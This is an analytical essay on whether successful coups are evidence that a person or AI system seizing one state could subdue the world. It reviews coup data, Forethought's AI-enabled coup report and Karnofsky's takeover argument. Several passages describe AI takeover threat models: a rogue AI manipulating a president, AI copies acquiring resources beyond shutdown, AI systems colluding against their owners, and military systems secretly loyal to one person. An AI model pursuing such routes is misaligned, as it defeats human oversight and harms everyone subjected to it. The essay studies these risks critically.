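# From Coup to World Takeover: Does Seizing One State Show That All of Humanity Could Be Subdued?

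## What does a coup capture, and how does the world differ from a state?

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of a state's central power by people inside its military or government. Coups are usually quick and often bloodless, and well over two hundred have succeeded since 1950. They are the clearest modern cases of a small group gaining control of a whole country, and some writers on AI risk take them as a sign that an AI system, or a few people commanding many AI systems, could gain control of the world in a similar way. Whether that follows depends on what plotters gain control of when they succeed, and on whether anything like it exists above the level of the state.

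### What counts as a coup

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne give a widely used definition of a coup in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which compares fourteen earlier studies. The attempt must target the chief executive, and the perpetrators must be soldiers or civilian officials within the state apparatus. It must also be illegal and overt, so a general who only advises a prime minister to step down, as Thailand's army chief did in 2008, has not staged a coup. The definition does not require any deaths. A coup succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne call somewhat arbitrary. By that rule the Soviet coup of 1991 failed, because its leaders removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

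Coups differ from revolutions, civil wars and conquests mainly in that the people who carry them out belong to the state apparatus. Revolutions draw on the mass of the population. In South Korea in 1960, for example, student protests drove out the president, Syngman Rhee, and no faction of the government was trying to take power. In a civil war, armed groups fight the state from outside it, as the FMLN guerrillas did in El Salvador in the 1980s. In a conquest, a foreign army overthrows the government, as Tanzania's did when it ended Idi Amin's rule in Uganda in 1979. A coup can still have foreign help. Powell and Thyne count the overthrow of Iran's prime minister in 1953 as a coup, despite the CIA's part in it, because Iranians carried it out.

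An elected leader who gradually removes the checks on the office is harder to classify. Such a leader wins power lawfully, then replaces judges, sidelines parliament and tilts the next election, often by steps that are each legal. No one unseats the executive, who makes these changes. In Syria in 1962, for instance, Khaled el-Azm became premier by a parliamentary vote, dissolved the parliament and ruled by decree, all within the constitution. Powell and Thyne don't count this case as a coup, nor do they count 52 sudden seizures of extra power by sitting leaders, known as *autogolpes* or self-coups.

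This exclusion matters for AI-enabled coups, in which a person or small group uses advanced AI to seize a state. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, names heads of state and the leaders of AI companies among the most likely plotters in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Powell and Thyne's historical count covers a narrower set of events. It would not include a president who used loyal AI systems to seize total power, or a chief executive who did so without holding a government post.

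### What the plotters inherit

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Other people can be violent, but only the state can send armed men to someone's door and have most of the neighbours accept its right to do so. Practical control matters more than legitimacy for the study of coups, so the monopoly of force here means a state's effective control of organised violence on its territory. This control is always a matter of degree. For example, several of the Sahel states where soldiers have recently taken power were fighting insurgencies that held parts of the countryside.

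This control consists mostly of people following instructions. A brigade moves when the defence ministry orders it to, partly because its commander expects the other brigades to obey and does not want to be the only one refusing. Police officers arrest people, and courts send them to prison. Tax offices collect the money that pays soldiers, police and judges. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on personnel, civil servants and a workforce.

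Plotters who take the top of this structure don't have to build any of it. The morning after a successful coup, the same sergeants report to the same barracks and the same customs officers collect duties at the same border posts. Most citizens go to work, whatever they think of the new rulers, because everyone else does. The plotters may also gain foreign recognition. Powell told the US broadcaster Voice of America, for its *Coups in Africa*, that during the Cold War an unwritten rule gave legitimacy to whoever controlled the capital, although foreign governments have since become much less tolerant of coups.

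Coup leaders benefit from starting near the top of the state. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026), in *Coup leaders*, a dataset covering 1950 to 2020, find that soldiers lead most coups and that high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders. Plotters also choose targets that would help them take control from the top. Soldiers who tried to overthrow Niger's ruling junta in August 2026 attacked an air base in the capital, then made for the presidential palace and the national broadcaster, according to the *Financial Times* report summarised in *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026). Rulers give orders from the palace and use the broadcaster to tell the country who is in charge.

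Capturing an office is worthwhile only if the people below it keep following its orders, and their obedience is always uncertain. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, already held one of the country's highest offices when he attempted a coup in 1962, but he failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Governments facing revolution also depend on obedience. Katz (2026), in *Durable, Fickle, or Irrelevant?*, cites the historian Crane Brinton's observation that no government has fallen to attackers before losing control of its armed forces or the ability to use them effectively.

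### How often coups succeed, and where

Powell and Thyne's original dataset has 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They have updated it since, and the newest full breakdown, which VOA published with data to October 2023, has 492 attempts, 245 successes and 247 failures. The Council on Foreign Relations' policy guide *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (July 2026) still gives the total as "more than 490". The exact totals will change, because Powell has tentatively added the August 2026 attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions to come.

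Other counts differ because they define coups differently. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, including 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. Powell and Thyne sensibly leave out plots because governments invent them to justify repression, but this also removes many schemes that never led to an attempt.

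About half of all coup attempts succeed, but this rate overstates the chance that a coup would succeed in a country picked at random, because plotters choose where and when to try. A failed coup can mean prison or execution, so officers who expect to lose mostly don't try. Suppose that in ten of a hundred states a coup would have a 50% chance of success, and officers try. In the other ninety the chance is 1%, and nobody tries. Historians would record ten attempts and about five successes, a rate of 50%, while a coup launched in a randomly chosen state would succeed about 6% of the time.

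The recorded coup attempts do look like a selected sample. There have been 492 since 1950, or about four for every hundred country-years (counting each state once per year, for a total of more than 12,000). Africa accounts for 220 of the attempts and Europe for 17. Powell told VOA that coups have become increasingly limited to the poorest countries. Of the seven African states where soldiers had recently taken over, six had economies smaller than $22 billion in 2022, compared with $25 trillion for the United States.

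Rulers also try to discourage coup attempts, often by counterbalancing, which means keeping several armed forces under separate command so that none can seize the state alone. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) starts from the expectation that this makes plots harder to organise, because soldiers have more people to coordinate with. Coups prevented this way do not appear in any dataset.

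Coup data from Africa are consistent with plotters becoming choosier over time. Attempts fell from 39 in the 1990s to 17 in the 2010s, while the success rate rose from 41% to 47%. Nine of the 14 attempts between 2020 and October 2023 succeeded. But these numbers are small, and the success rate dipped to 36% in the 2000s, so I would not rely on the trend.

Few of the coup attempts in this record took place in the countries that matter most for AI. Forethought notes that coups have been rare in stable democracies, and we can infer little about the United States or China from a 50% success rate drawn largely from poor and unstable states. The scarcity of attempts leaves the odds there uncertain, though it suggests that the people best placed to try have expected to lose.

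### A world of separate armies

The United Nations has 193 member states, and nearly all of them have armed forces. Tempo's *10 Largest Armies in the World by Active Personnel in 2026* puts China first with about 2 million active troops, followed by India with 1.4 million and the United States, Russia, North Korea and Ukraine with about 1.3 million each. The ten largest armies have roughly 10.9 million troops combined. The world total is a rougher estimate, probably above 20 million, depending on how many paramilitary forces one includes. Someone who captured the entire Chinese military would command fewer than one in five of the soldiers in the top ten alone.

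Headcounts are a crude measure of power because they count a conscript with a rifle the same as a submariner. Spending is a slightly better measure. The International Institute for Strategic Studies estimates that world defence spending reached $2.63 trillion in 2025 (Forces News, *Rising tensions drive global defence spending to record $2.63 trillion*), and a few rich states account for much of it.

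Nuclear weapons are a major difference between seizing one state and subduing the world, because a nuclear-armed state with few soldiers can still make its own conquest ruinous for the attacker. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use and 4,012 of those deployed. Some of the nine hide part of their arsenal at sea or on mobile launchers so that they can retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked first, which is called a second-strike capability.

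When Pakistan's army staged a coup in 1999, a year after the country's first nuclear tests, it gained control of Pakistan's warheads but no say over India's.

Capturing any one office would not change that. The UN Secretary-General has no army, so a group that stormed the UN's headquarters in New York would control only the building and any hostages it took. The Security Council can authorise force, but member states must supply the troops, and any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In late 2021, Russia and China blocked new sanctions on the leaders of Mali's coup, according to VOA.

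Alliances come closer to a shared command. An American president has great influence over allies that rely on American weapons, intelligence and nuclear protection, and plotters in Washington would inherit some of it. But allied governments keep final control of their own forces, and this influence depends on trust, which a coup might well destroy.

Niger is a small example of how the authority seized in a coup stops at the border. After soldiers overthrew its elected president in July 2023, the West African bloc ECOWAS imposed sanctions and threatened to invade. The junta kept power in Niger, but it could not order the neighbouring armies to stand down, just as the neighbours could not order it to leave.

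### The scaling problem

A world takeover occurs when one actor gains power that the rest of humanity together cannot resist or reverse. This requires much more power than being the strongest state or ruling one country for good. An AI takeover is a world takeover by AI systems acting for their own ends. Humans could also carry out a world takeover, for instance a group that staged an AI-enabled coup in a powerful country and then extended its power over the rest of the world.

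In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology or other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. An actor could have this advantage without taking over the world, because it might choose not to use it.

The gap between capturing one state's monopoly of force and subduing a world of many separately armed states is the scaling problem. As an argument it runs:

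1. A coup works by capturing an office that a state's armed forces and administration already obey.
2. What the plotters gain is therefore command of that state's forces and administration.
3. No office exists that the armed forces of all states obey.
4. So a successful coup, even in the strongest state, leaves every other state's forces outside the plotters' command.
5. So the success of coups is not, by itself, evidence that whoever seizes one state can subdue the rest.

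The conclusion is about evidence. It leaves open whether a world takeover is possible, and it would be a poor reason for calm if some other route led from one state to all of them. One way to see its force is to split the probability in two:

P(takeover by way of a coup) = P(seizing the state) × P(subduing the rest, given that state)

Coup data bear only on the first factor. The second depends on matters that the data do not cover, so even if the first factor were one, the product could be anything from zero to one.

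One such matter is how other governments would react. They might join together against the rising power, which scholars of international relations call balancing, or side with it, which they call bandwagoning. Another is whether the separately armed states have independent defenses. If their weapons and communications ran on the same software, one fault or compromise could disable the defenses of many states at once, which is called a common-cause failure. An attacker would then no longer need to defeat them one at a time.

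## Do AI takeover arguments that cite coups overlook the gap?

The scaling problem is a problem for anyone who cites coups to show that an AI system could overpower humanity, because they must also consider armies outside the seized state, such as India's. Someone who cites coups only to show that a few people could seize the United States doesn't have to. Writers on AI risk have made both kinds of claim, sometimes in the same document, and the more careful ones recognize that taking over one state is different from taking over the world.

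### Coups as evidence about one state

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar mostly make the smaller claim, that someone with advanced AI could seize a country, including an established democracy. They use past coups to show how few soldiers plotters have needed when the rest of the army did not intervene: 150 in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. Other units may hold back because they fear bloodshed, because the plotters have intimidated key people, or because nobody understands what is happening until it is too late.

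These numbers are relevant to the report's concern about armies that have replaced only some of their soldiers with autonomous machines. If sixty men could topple a president, someone who controlled a modest share of a country's military robots might manage it too. This is a sensible use of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the same person could subdue any other country.

Gabon is a poor example, though. The report dates the coup to 1963 and calls it a success, but soldiers seized President Léon M'Ba in February 1964, and French paratroopers restored him to office within days, so the coup failed under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. The plotters had dealt with Gabon's own forces but could not stop France from intervening.

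Davidson's account of how a coup works is also about a single country. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), he describes plotters who declare themselves in charge. Their declaration becomes even more credible when people notice that nobody is really opposing them and that the military, which the old government commanded, is acting on the declaration.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies should govern the systems they use internally, treats AI-enabled coups as a threat to elected governments. Traditional coups need many human conspirators, while a small group with highly advanced AI might need hardly any. The primer also says AI companies may acquire intelligence analysis and cyberweapons that rival those of states. These capabilities would matter abroad too, but the danger it describes is that citizens lose control of their own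 government.

The stories in Forethought's report also end with the seizure of a single country. In one, Nathan Reeves, who heads a US government AI project, arranges for the military's drones, tanks and communication networks to be secretly loyal to Reeves alone. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The story does not mention the foreign power again, though it is presumably still armed. That is enough for a story about seizing the United States, but a story about seizing the world would still have to explain how Reeves subdued other countries.

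### The leading AI state as a first step

The report does make the larger claim once, in a short passage on why AI-enabled coups matter. Very rapid AI development might give one country extreme dominance over all other powers, the authors write, so a successful coup in the country at the frontier of AI (currently the United States, possibly China later) could ultimately let its leaders take effective control of the rest of the world. A footnote lists four ways in which a major power with superintelligence might gain that dominance:

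- preventing other countries from developing powerful AI;
- developing military technologies that change the strategic balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did;
- sustaining faster economic growth than the rest of the world;
- seizing control of solar energy beyond the Earth, once the technology exists.

Each of these is something a state does to other states, so none of them is much like a coup. A lawfully elected government with the same lead in AI could do them just as well. In this part of the argument, the coup determines who commands the dominant state, but the state is dominant because of its lead in AI. Elsewhere, the report cites Britain's conquests after the industrial revolution, rather than any coup, as a precedent for economic power turning into military power.

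The next footnote distinguishes the two outcomes in discussing "lock-in", the idea that AI systems could preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. Coup leaders with complete global dominance could lock in their control, but if they held only one state, outsiders could prevent it. The footnote adds that states might sign non-interference treaties that are themselves locked in. The coup leaders could then rule one country forever with its neighbours' consent, which would be dreadful for the people living there but would not be a world takeover.

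So the authors have not overlooked the gap. They argue that going from one state to the whole world would be possible with a very large lead in AI. Their main reason for taking such leads seriously is Davidson's estimate that, once AI fully automates AI research, there is a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in four months. In that case, a project four months ahead would have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier.

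This estimate is about AI projects, but going from seizing one state to subduing the world requires a lead over other countries. If the two best projects were both American, one executive might have overwhelming capabilities inside the United States, and the country might be far ahead of China. If the second-best project were Chinese, the same executive could be well placed to seize the US government but would then face a rival a few months behind. The report also notes that competitors might catch up cheaply or steal the leader's models, although it considers the reasons to expect concentration stronger.

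*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument, starting from the power that the US president and the Chinese General Secretary already hold. It argues that a rogue AI's simplest strategy is probably to persuade or manipulate the president, which would give it the use of the whole security apparatus without having to build anything. It adds that foreign conquerors have usually worked through local rulers too. The United States governed occupied Japan through the emperor and the existing bureaucracy, whereas dismantling the Iraqi state in 2003 produced chaos.

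This argument applies the logic of a coup to AI, and it is persuasive for a single state. The Japanese example also shows its limit, because the Americans could use the emperor's bureaucracy only after Japan had lost a war.

The same essay states the scaling objection most plainly when it says that seizing one state "does not by itself guarantee permanent global control". Competition between major powers might instead lead to a standoff between two blocs or to an arms race, depending on whether one side gains a decisive advantage or the two stay roughly matched. But the essay gives this only one paragraph near the end, where it sets interstate competition aside as beyond its scope. Just before that, it names Xi Jinping as probably the most likely candidate for "universe dictator", which assumes that someone has already won the competition. The essay's case for worrying about presidents and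 general secretaries doesn't depend on that phrase, but a case for a universe dictator would need the analysis of interstate competition that the essay leaves out.

### What a tight race would change

Finnveden, who co-wrote the Forethought report, has described when seizing one state would not lead to taking over the world. He did so in the comments under the LessWrong post that announced the report, during a dispute over a slightly different question, whether a coup by humans would make a later AI takeover less likely. Finnveden thought it would, partly because a coup would end the race between AI developers inside the country. Another commenter objected that reckless competition would continue in the international race.

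Finnveden replied that AI capabilities must already be high by the time an AI-enabled coup is possible. A country that also had a big lead would probably soon be able to end the international race, and people willing to stage a coup at home would probably be willing to end the race too. He then conceded, "But if the international race is very tight, that argument doesn't work." He wrote this in a comment thread, and his profile says that his views are his own, so it doesn't count as a correction to the report, but the condition is clearer there than in the report.

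His first point deserves more attention than it got in the exchange. An AI-enabled coup would tell us something about AI, which the coup in Ghana did not. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one country has a commanding lead in AI and a 70% chance that the race is tight. Suppose also that an AI-enabled coup in the leading country has a 20% chance of happening in the first case and a 5% chance in the second. These figures are invented, but with them the news of such a coup would raise the probability of a commanding lead from 30% to about 63%:

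(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.63

How much a coup should change our view of world takeover depends on how the plotters carried it out. If a president simply gave orders to robot soldiers that the army had designed to obey the president, the plotters inherited their force, as plotters usually do. They needed obedient machines but no lead over anyone, so the chances of a coup might be nearly the same in a tight race. If a company secretly built its own weapons and used them to overthrow the US government, that would be much stronger evidence. Even then, the lesson for foreign wars would be limited, because in Forethought's version the company's drones strike key military and government officials, which still avoids a fight with the whole army.

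Finnveden also raised the possibility that the human leader of a coup has not really won. AI systems might be certain to win eventually, and might keep the leader in place for a while because it is convenient for international politics. Other governments would still matter in that scenario, because the AI systems would have taken over one country and would be using its ruler to deal with the rest.

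### Chile as a precedent for AI takeover

The charge of overlooking the gap applies better to writers who use a national coup as a precedent for AI takeover as a whole. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, pairs each of six kinds of catastrophe with a historical analogue. For "sudden loss of control", which Chin equates with AI takeover, the analogue is the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973.

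Salvador Allende's coalition raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973, six months before the military overthrew it. Thousands of people were reportedly killed and tens of thousands tortured during the seventeen years of dictatorship that followed. Chin uses the case to argue that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful actor with hostile aims, and that such an event is hard to prevent or reverse. Chin says the "evident difference" from an AI takeover is that humans carried out the coup. A sufficiently autonomous AI might one day organise something similar through remote coordination, perhaps with few outward signs beforehand.

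The comparison also leaves out that the Chilean officers took over only one country's army. Five years later, Argentina's junta was preparing to invade Chile over three islands in the Beagle Channel, and the two countries settled the dispute only after the Pope mediated. The change in Chile wasn't permanent either. Chileans voted against extending Augusto Pinochet's rule in 1988, and a civilian president took office in 1990.

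Chile supports the narrower points about speed and secrecy. A military can plan a coup without the government finding out in time, and electoral support does little to protect a government once the army turns against it. But in Chin's model of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons, builds drones and drives humanity extinct. Chin takes this sequence from a work of fiction, and says so. The weapons account for the worldwide result in that story, and the coup in Chile provides no evidence about whether an AI could build or use them.

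The paper covers rivalry between states as a separate catastrophe, with the Cold War as its analogue. Chin acknowledges that real risks interact, but does not consider whether the rivals in one scenario would hinder the takeover in another.

### The inference in premises

None of these writers sets out the whole inference from coups to the world. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Small groups have seized whole states while most of the armed forces stood aside.
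2. With advanced AI, a small group, or AI systems acting for themselves, could seize the state that leads the world in AI.
3. **Whoever held that state could go on to subdue all the others, even if they worked together.**
4. So a small group or an AI system could take over the world.

The historical record establishes the first premise but only weakly supports the second, because so few coups have happened in countries like the United States or China. Most of the support for the second premise has to come from claims about AI, such as Forethought's argument that machines could obey orders that human soldiers would refuse.

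Evidence from coups cannot support the premise in bold. Even if ten times as many coups had succeeded since 1950, we could not infer from them whether a new ruler in Washington could disarm Russia.

### Who offers another argument for the step to the world

Some of the best-known arguments for AI takeover do not rely on coups as evidence. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. On the estimates Karnofsky used, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and perhaps 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies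 could earn money, pay for more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. They could also recruit human allies and develop weapons from places where nobody could switch them off.

Karnofsky compares the fighting to a civil war or revolution in which the rebels mostly behave until they see a real chance of winning together. He also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and would keep each other in check. He replies that if the AI systems on all sides shared goals that humans did not, and were willing to cooperate, dividing them among many owners would not protect anyone. This addresses the scaling problem, because armies that depend on the same set of conspirators are no longer independent of each other. The reply depends on the strong assumption that systems built by rival companies and governments would side with each other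 against their owners, which Karnofsky took as a premise in order to ask what would follow from it.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, made a related argument in 2023 that gives more weight to bargaining. In his scenario, AI systems win allies among human governments, and robot armies stop obeying the states that built them.

Economic growth provides a different argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI total begins to rival the human one, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Growth that fast could turn a small lead into a huge one and give one country, company or person power over the whole world. They list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main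 challenges of the period. A coup is one way to gain that control, but the argument would apply equally to a government that stayed in office lawfully.

Specialists in international relations disagree about whether any lead would be enough. They call the present world an anarchy because no authority stands above states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn this anarchy into a hierarchy, and warn that an AI beyond human control might put itself at the top. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. Others they cite expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

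Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming attack could make states quick to strike in a crisis, even if the fear were mistaken. Plotters who had just seized the leading AI state would therefore risk attack by rivals who suspected that the plotters could dominate them, whether or not they really could.

The order of events also matters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first actor to build sufficiently powerful AI could use its advantage to neutralise its opponents and make its position permanent. It then cites Forethought's report for a problem with this plan, which is that the winning state might not remain internally stable. In this scenario, the coup comes after one state has subdued the others. If the United States had already disarmed every other country and could enforce its orders abroad, plotters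 in Washington could take over the world by taking control of the United States alone.

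## Why does the method of a coup stop at the border?

Plotters with few soldiers can win a coup because most of the army joins them or stays in its barracks. Whether the same method could work beyond the border depends on why soldiers do this and whether foreign soldiers ever would.

### Making a coup look finished

The most detailed answer comes from *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. He assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. Seven of the eight cases he studied closely took place in Ghana, and the other was the failed Soviet coup of 1991.

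Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Earlier writers had treated it either as a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little to do with the side they took. They looked after themselves and their soldiers by joining whoever seemed likelier to win, as the historian Danny Orbach relates in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017).

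Singh's model is a standard game called the battle of the sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go, and each would rather go to the other's choice than go out alone. In a coup, some officers prefer the government and some prefer the plotters, but nearly all would rather serve the side they like less than fight their own army. The game therefore has two stable outcomes. Everyone may obey the old government because they expect the others to, or everyone may obey the new one for the same reason.

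The plotters try to move the army from one outcome to the other by making the coup look finished before it is. They seize the main radio or television station and announce that they have already won with the army's support. They also occupy buildings that matter mostly as symbols. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that a parliament building has no tactical relevance, but that holding it shows who is in charge. Davidson described another trick to AXRP, in which the plotters call the senior commanders together and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. Each commander hears no objection and concludes that the others support it.

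Unlike a private message, a broadcast lets each officer who hears it know that every other officer has heard it too. This shared knowledge lets them all change sides together. A broadcast can also save a government. When soldiers attempted a coup in Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform and opposed them, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup.

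### Ten units and a radio station

Suppose an army has 100 units of equal strength, and each commander will join whichever side they expect most of the other units to join. Ten units revolt. They would lose a battle against the other 90.

Now take one of the ninety commanders, who can see ten units on the plotters' side and has to guess about the remaining 89. If the commander thinks that each of these will join the plotters with probability *q*, the number expected on the plotters' side is

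10 + 89*q*

which passes half of 99 once *q* is above about 44%. If no unit had revolted yet, *q* would have to pass 50%. So the ten units change the commander's sum surprisingly little. On an ordinary morning *q* is close to zero, and most of the work falls to the radio station, which has to raise it past 44% in ninety minds at once. After that the process feeds itself, because every unit that declares for the plotters gives the others another reason to do so. All ninety commanders might privately prefer the old government and still end up serving the new one.

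Real commanders differ. Some will move early and others only when the result is beyond doubt, and a coup can stall when too few will move in between.

### Why rank matters

If the theory is right, senior officers should succeed more often, because a claim to have the army's support is more believable from the head of the army than from a captain. Singh grouped coup attempts by whether they were led from the top of the military (usually by generals), the middle (majors to colonels) or the bottom (captains and below), and found that the chance of success rises with rank.

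*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar pattern in 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Attempts led by officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, against 29% for other officers. The study classified leaders by political position rather than by rank alone. Gamal Abdel Nasser, for example, counts as an outsider in Egypt's 1952 coup but as an insider in the 1954 coup, because by then he sat on the ruling junta, though he was still a colonel.

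These numbers fit Singh's theory without proving it. Sutton (2016) points out in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, that senior officers may also simply command more force. Other critics have found cases that fit less well. Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the flow of information but still lost when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over the state broadcaster, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh blames the plotters for having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. Orbach concludes more generally that nobody can monopolise the news in a modern country.

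Orbach also thinks Singh underrates ideology. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and the army's leaders were at first divided over whether to support them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Because soldiers on both sides accepted his word as final, no senior officer could go on supporting the rebels.

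We don't need to settle this dispute to answer the question of scale. If coups are coordination games, they need an army whose members are trying to stay together. If they are elections, they need officers who regard the choice of ruler as theirs to make, and if ideology decides them, they need beliefs that both sides share. These conditions seldom hold between armies of different states. Only the view of coups as battles would apply easily to foreign armies, and on that view small groups have the least chance, because they would have to win by fighting.

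### What changes for a foreign soldier

Suppose the plotters have won over all 100 units at home and now turn to a neighbouring country with an army of the same size. A commander there also wants to be on the same side as most of the army, but that means the neighbour's army. The sum therefore includes the other 99 units in that army and none of the plotters' 100. The commander's choice depends on how many fellow officers would defect to a foreign junta, and on any ordinary day almost none would.

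When plotters broadcast from the capital that they are in charge, soldiers at home learn whose orders to follow. The same broadcast would not change whom soldiers in the neighbouring country obey, because their own government would still be in office even if the announcement were true. If the plotters claimed to rule the neighbour as well, its soldiers would take the claim as a threat of invasion and expect one another to fight.

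A foreign officer would also gain very little by joining the plotters. An officer who sides with a successful coup at home keeps a command and a salary and may get a ministry, but one who sides with a foreign junta commits treason, and the conquerors may have no use for the defeated army. Many coups stay bloodless because soldiers are reluctant to shoot fellow soldiers, and that reluctance is much weaker against foreigners.

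Expectations can still decide a war. In the summer of 2021 many Afghan units made deals with the Taliban partly because they expected the units around them to do the same, and Kabul fell with little fighting. But the Taliban were Afghans offering the country another Afghan government, so their victory looks more like a coup than a foreign army's would. A much stronger invader might also frighten soldiers into surrendering, but they would be surrendering because of its superior strength. Coup plotters usually lack that strength, so they need to bluff.

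### A world that is already counterbalanced

Rulers who counterbalance their armies with presidential guards, militarised police or militias create inside one country the kind of division that exists between countries. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) tests the effects of counterbalancing with new data on states' security forces over time and case studies of sixteen coup attempts. De Bruin's later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), covers 110 countries.

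De Bruin finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with separate forces. Powell had expected such forces to protect rulers mainly by making plots harder to organise. In De Bruin's sixteen cases, twelve failed coups and four successful ones, this mattered less than some soldiers' willingness to resist. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a presidential guard has good reason to resist. The new rulers might disband it because the ousted leader could use it to stage a rebellion, and they cannot credibly promise not to.

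Kenya under Daniel arap Moi is one of these cases. In 1982 air force soldiers took over the radio station and announced that they had overthrown Moi. Singh would have advised much the same approach, but loyal troops and a paramilitary police unit defeated them.

Suppose everyone knows that 30 of the army's 100 units will resist whatever happens. A wavering commander then sees ten units with the plotters, 30 against them and 59 undecided, so *q* has to pass 67% instead of 44%. If 50 units are certain to resist, the plotters cannot reach a majority even if every undecided unit joins them.

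De Bruin does not find that counterbalancing reduces coup attempts, and an attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force. It is uncertain whether the new force causes this increase, because rulers who already fear a coup are the most likely to create new forces. New militias and intelligence services are associated with more attempts in the following year, while presidential guards and militarised police show no significant effect.

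Having several armed forces also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, because some of them may go on fighting. De Bruin compares the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with its coup of 1965, which grew into a civil war.

A world of separate armies resembles an extreme case of counterbalancing, because foreign forces answer to other commanders and would expect to lose their independence, and perhaps their existence, if the plotters won. They are also harder to absorb than a presidential guard, because each has its own territory, taxes and recruits. If guards who share a capital with the plotters will fight to avoid being disbanded, national armies have even more reason to fight. The result would be an international war, which is more severe than the escalation in De Bruin's data.

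Foreign armies resemble counterweights only in part, though. A counterweight exists to protect a particular ruler, so it has to act when plotters attack the palace. Foreign armies have no such duty, and most do not intervene in coups elsewhere. Separate states are therefore poor at reversing a coup in one country, but much better placed to stop its leaders from extending their rule. A ruler can also order several guard units to act together, whereas separate states may each leave the fighting to others. So we can infer little from the size of De Bruin's effect about how well the world's armies would resist a common enemy.

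Counterbalanced forces are also vulnerable because, unlike separate states, they all ultimately answer to the same ruler. A president who stages a self-coup may command the army, the guard and the police together.

### Pakistan in 1999

Pakistan had nuclear weapons when its army seized power in 1999. On 12 October, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, who was on a flight home from Sri Lanka. The army overthrew Sharif within hours, without bloodshed. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (1999), Todd Sechser writes that the military's uniform support for the coup was unusual, and warns that rival factions in a divided army might have fought over the warheads.

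In practice, the army already controlled the arsenal. Khan (2012), a Pakistani brigadier, writes in *Pakistan* that the president had handed the programme's secret documents to army headquarters in July 1993, and that the army had coordinated the programme since then. Sechser cites a Pakistani newspaper's report that the prime minister had final authority to launch, but calls this authority merely symbolic because the weapons had no coded locks.

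The coup joined political authority to the army's existing control of the weapons. Six months earlier, Musharraf had proposed a new command body for them, chaired by the prime minister. Sharif approved it in principle but asked the foreign minister to examine it, because he feared giving the military a larger role. The body was created in February 2000 with Musharraf as chairman, as the Stimson Center records.

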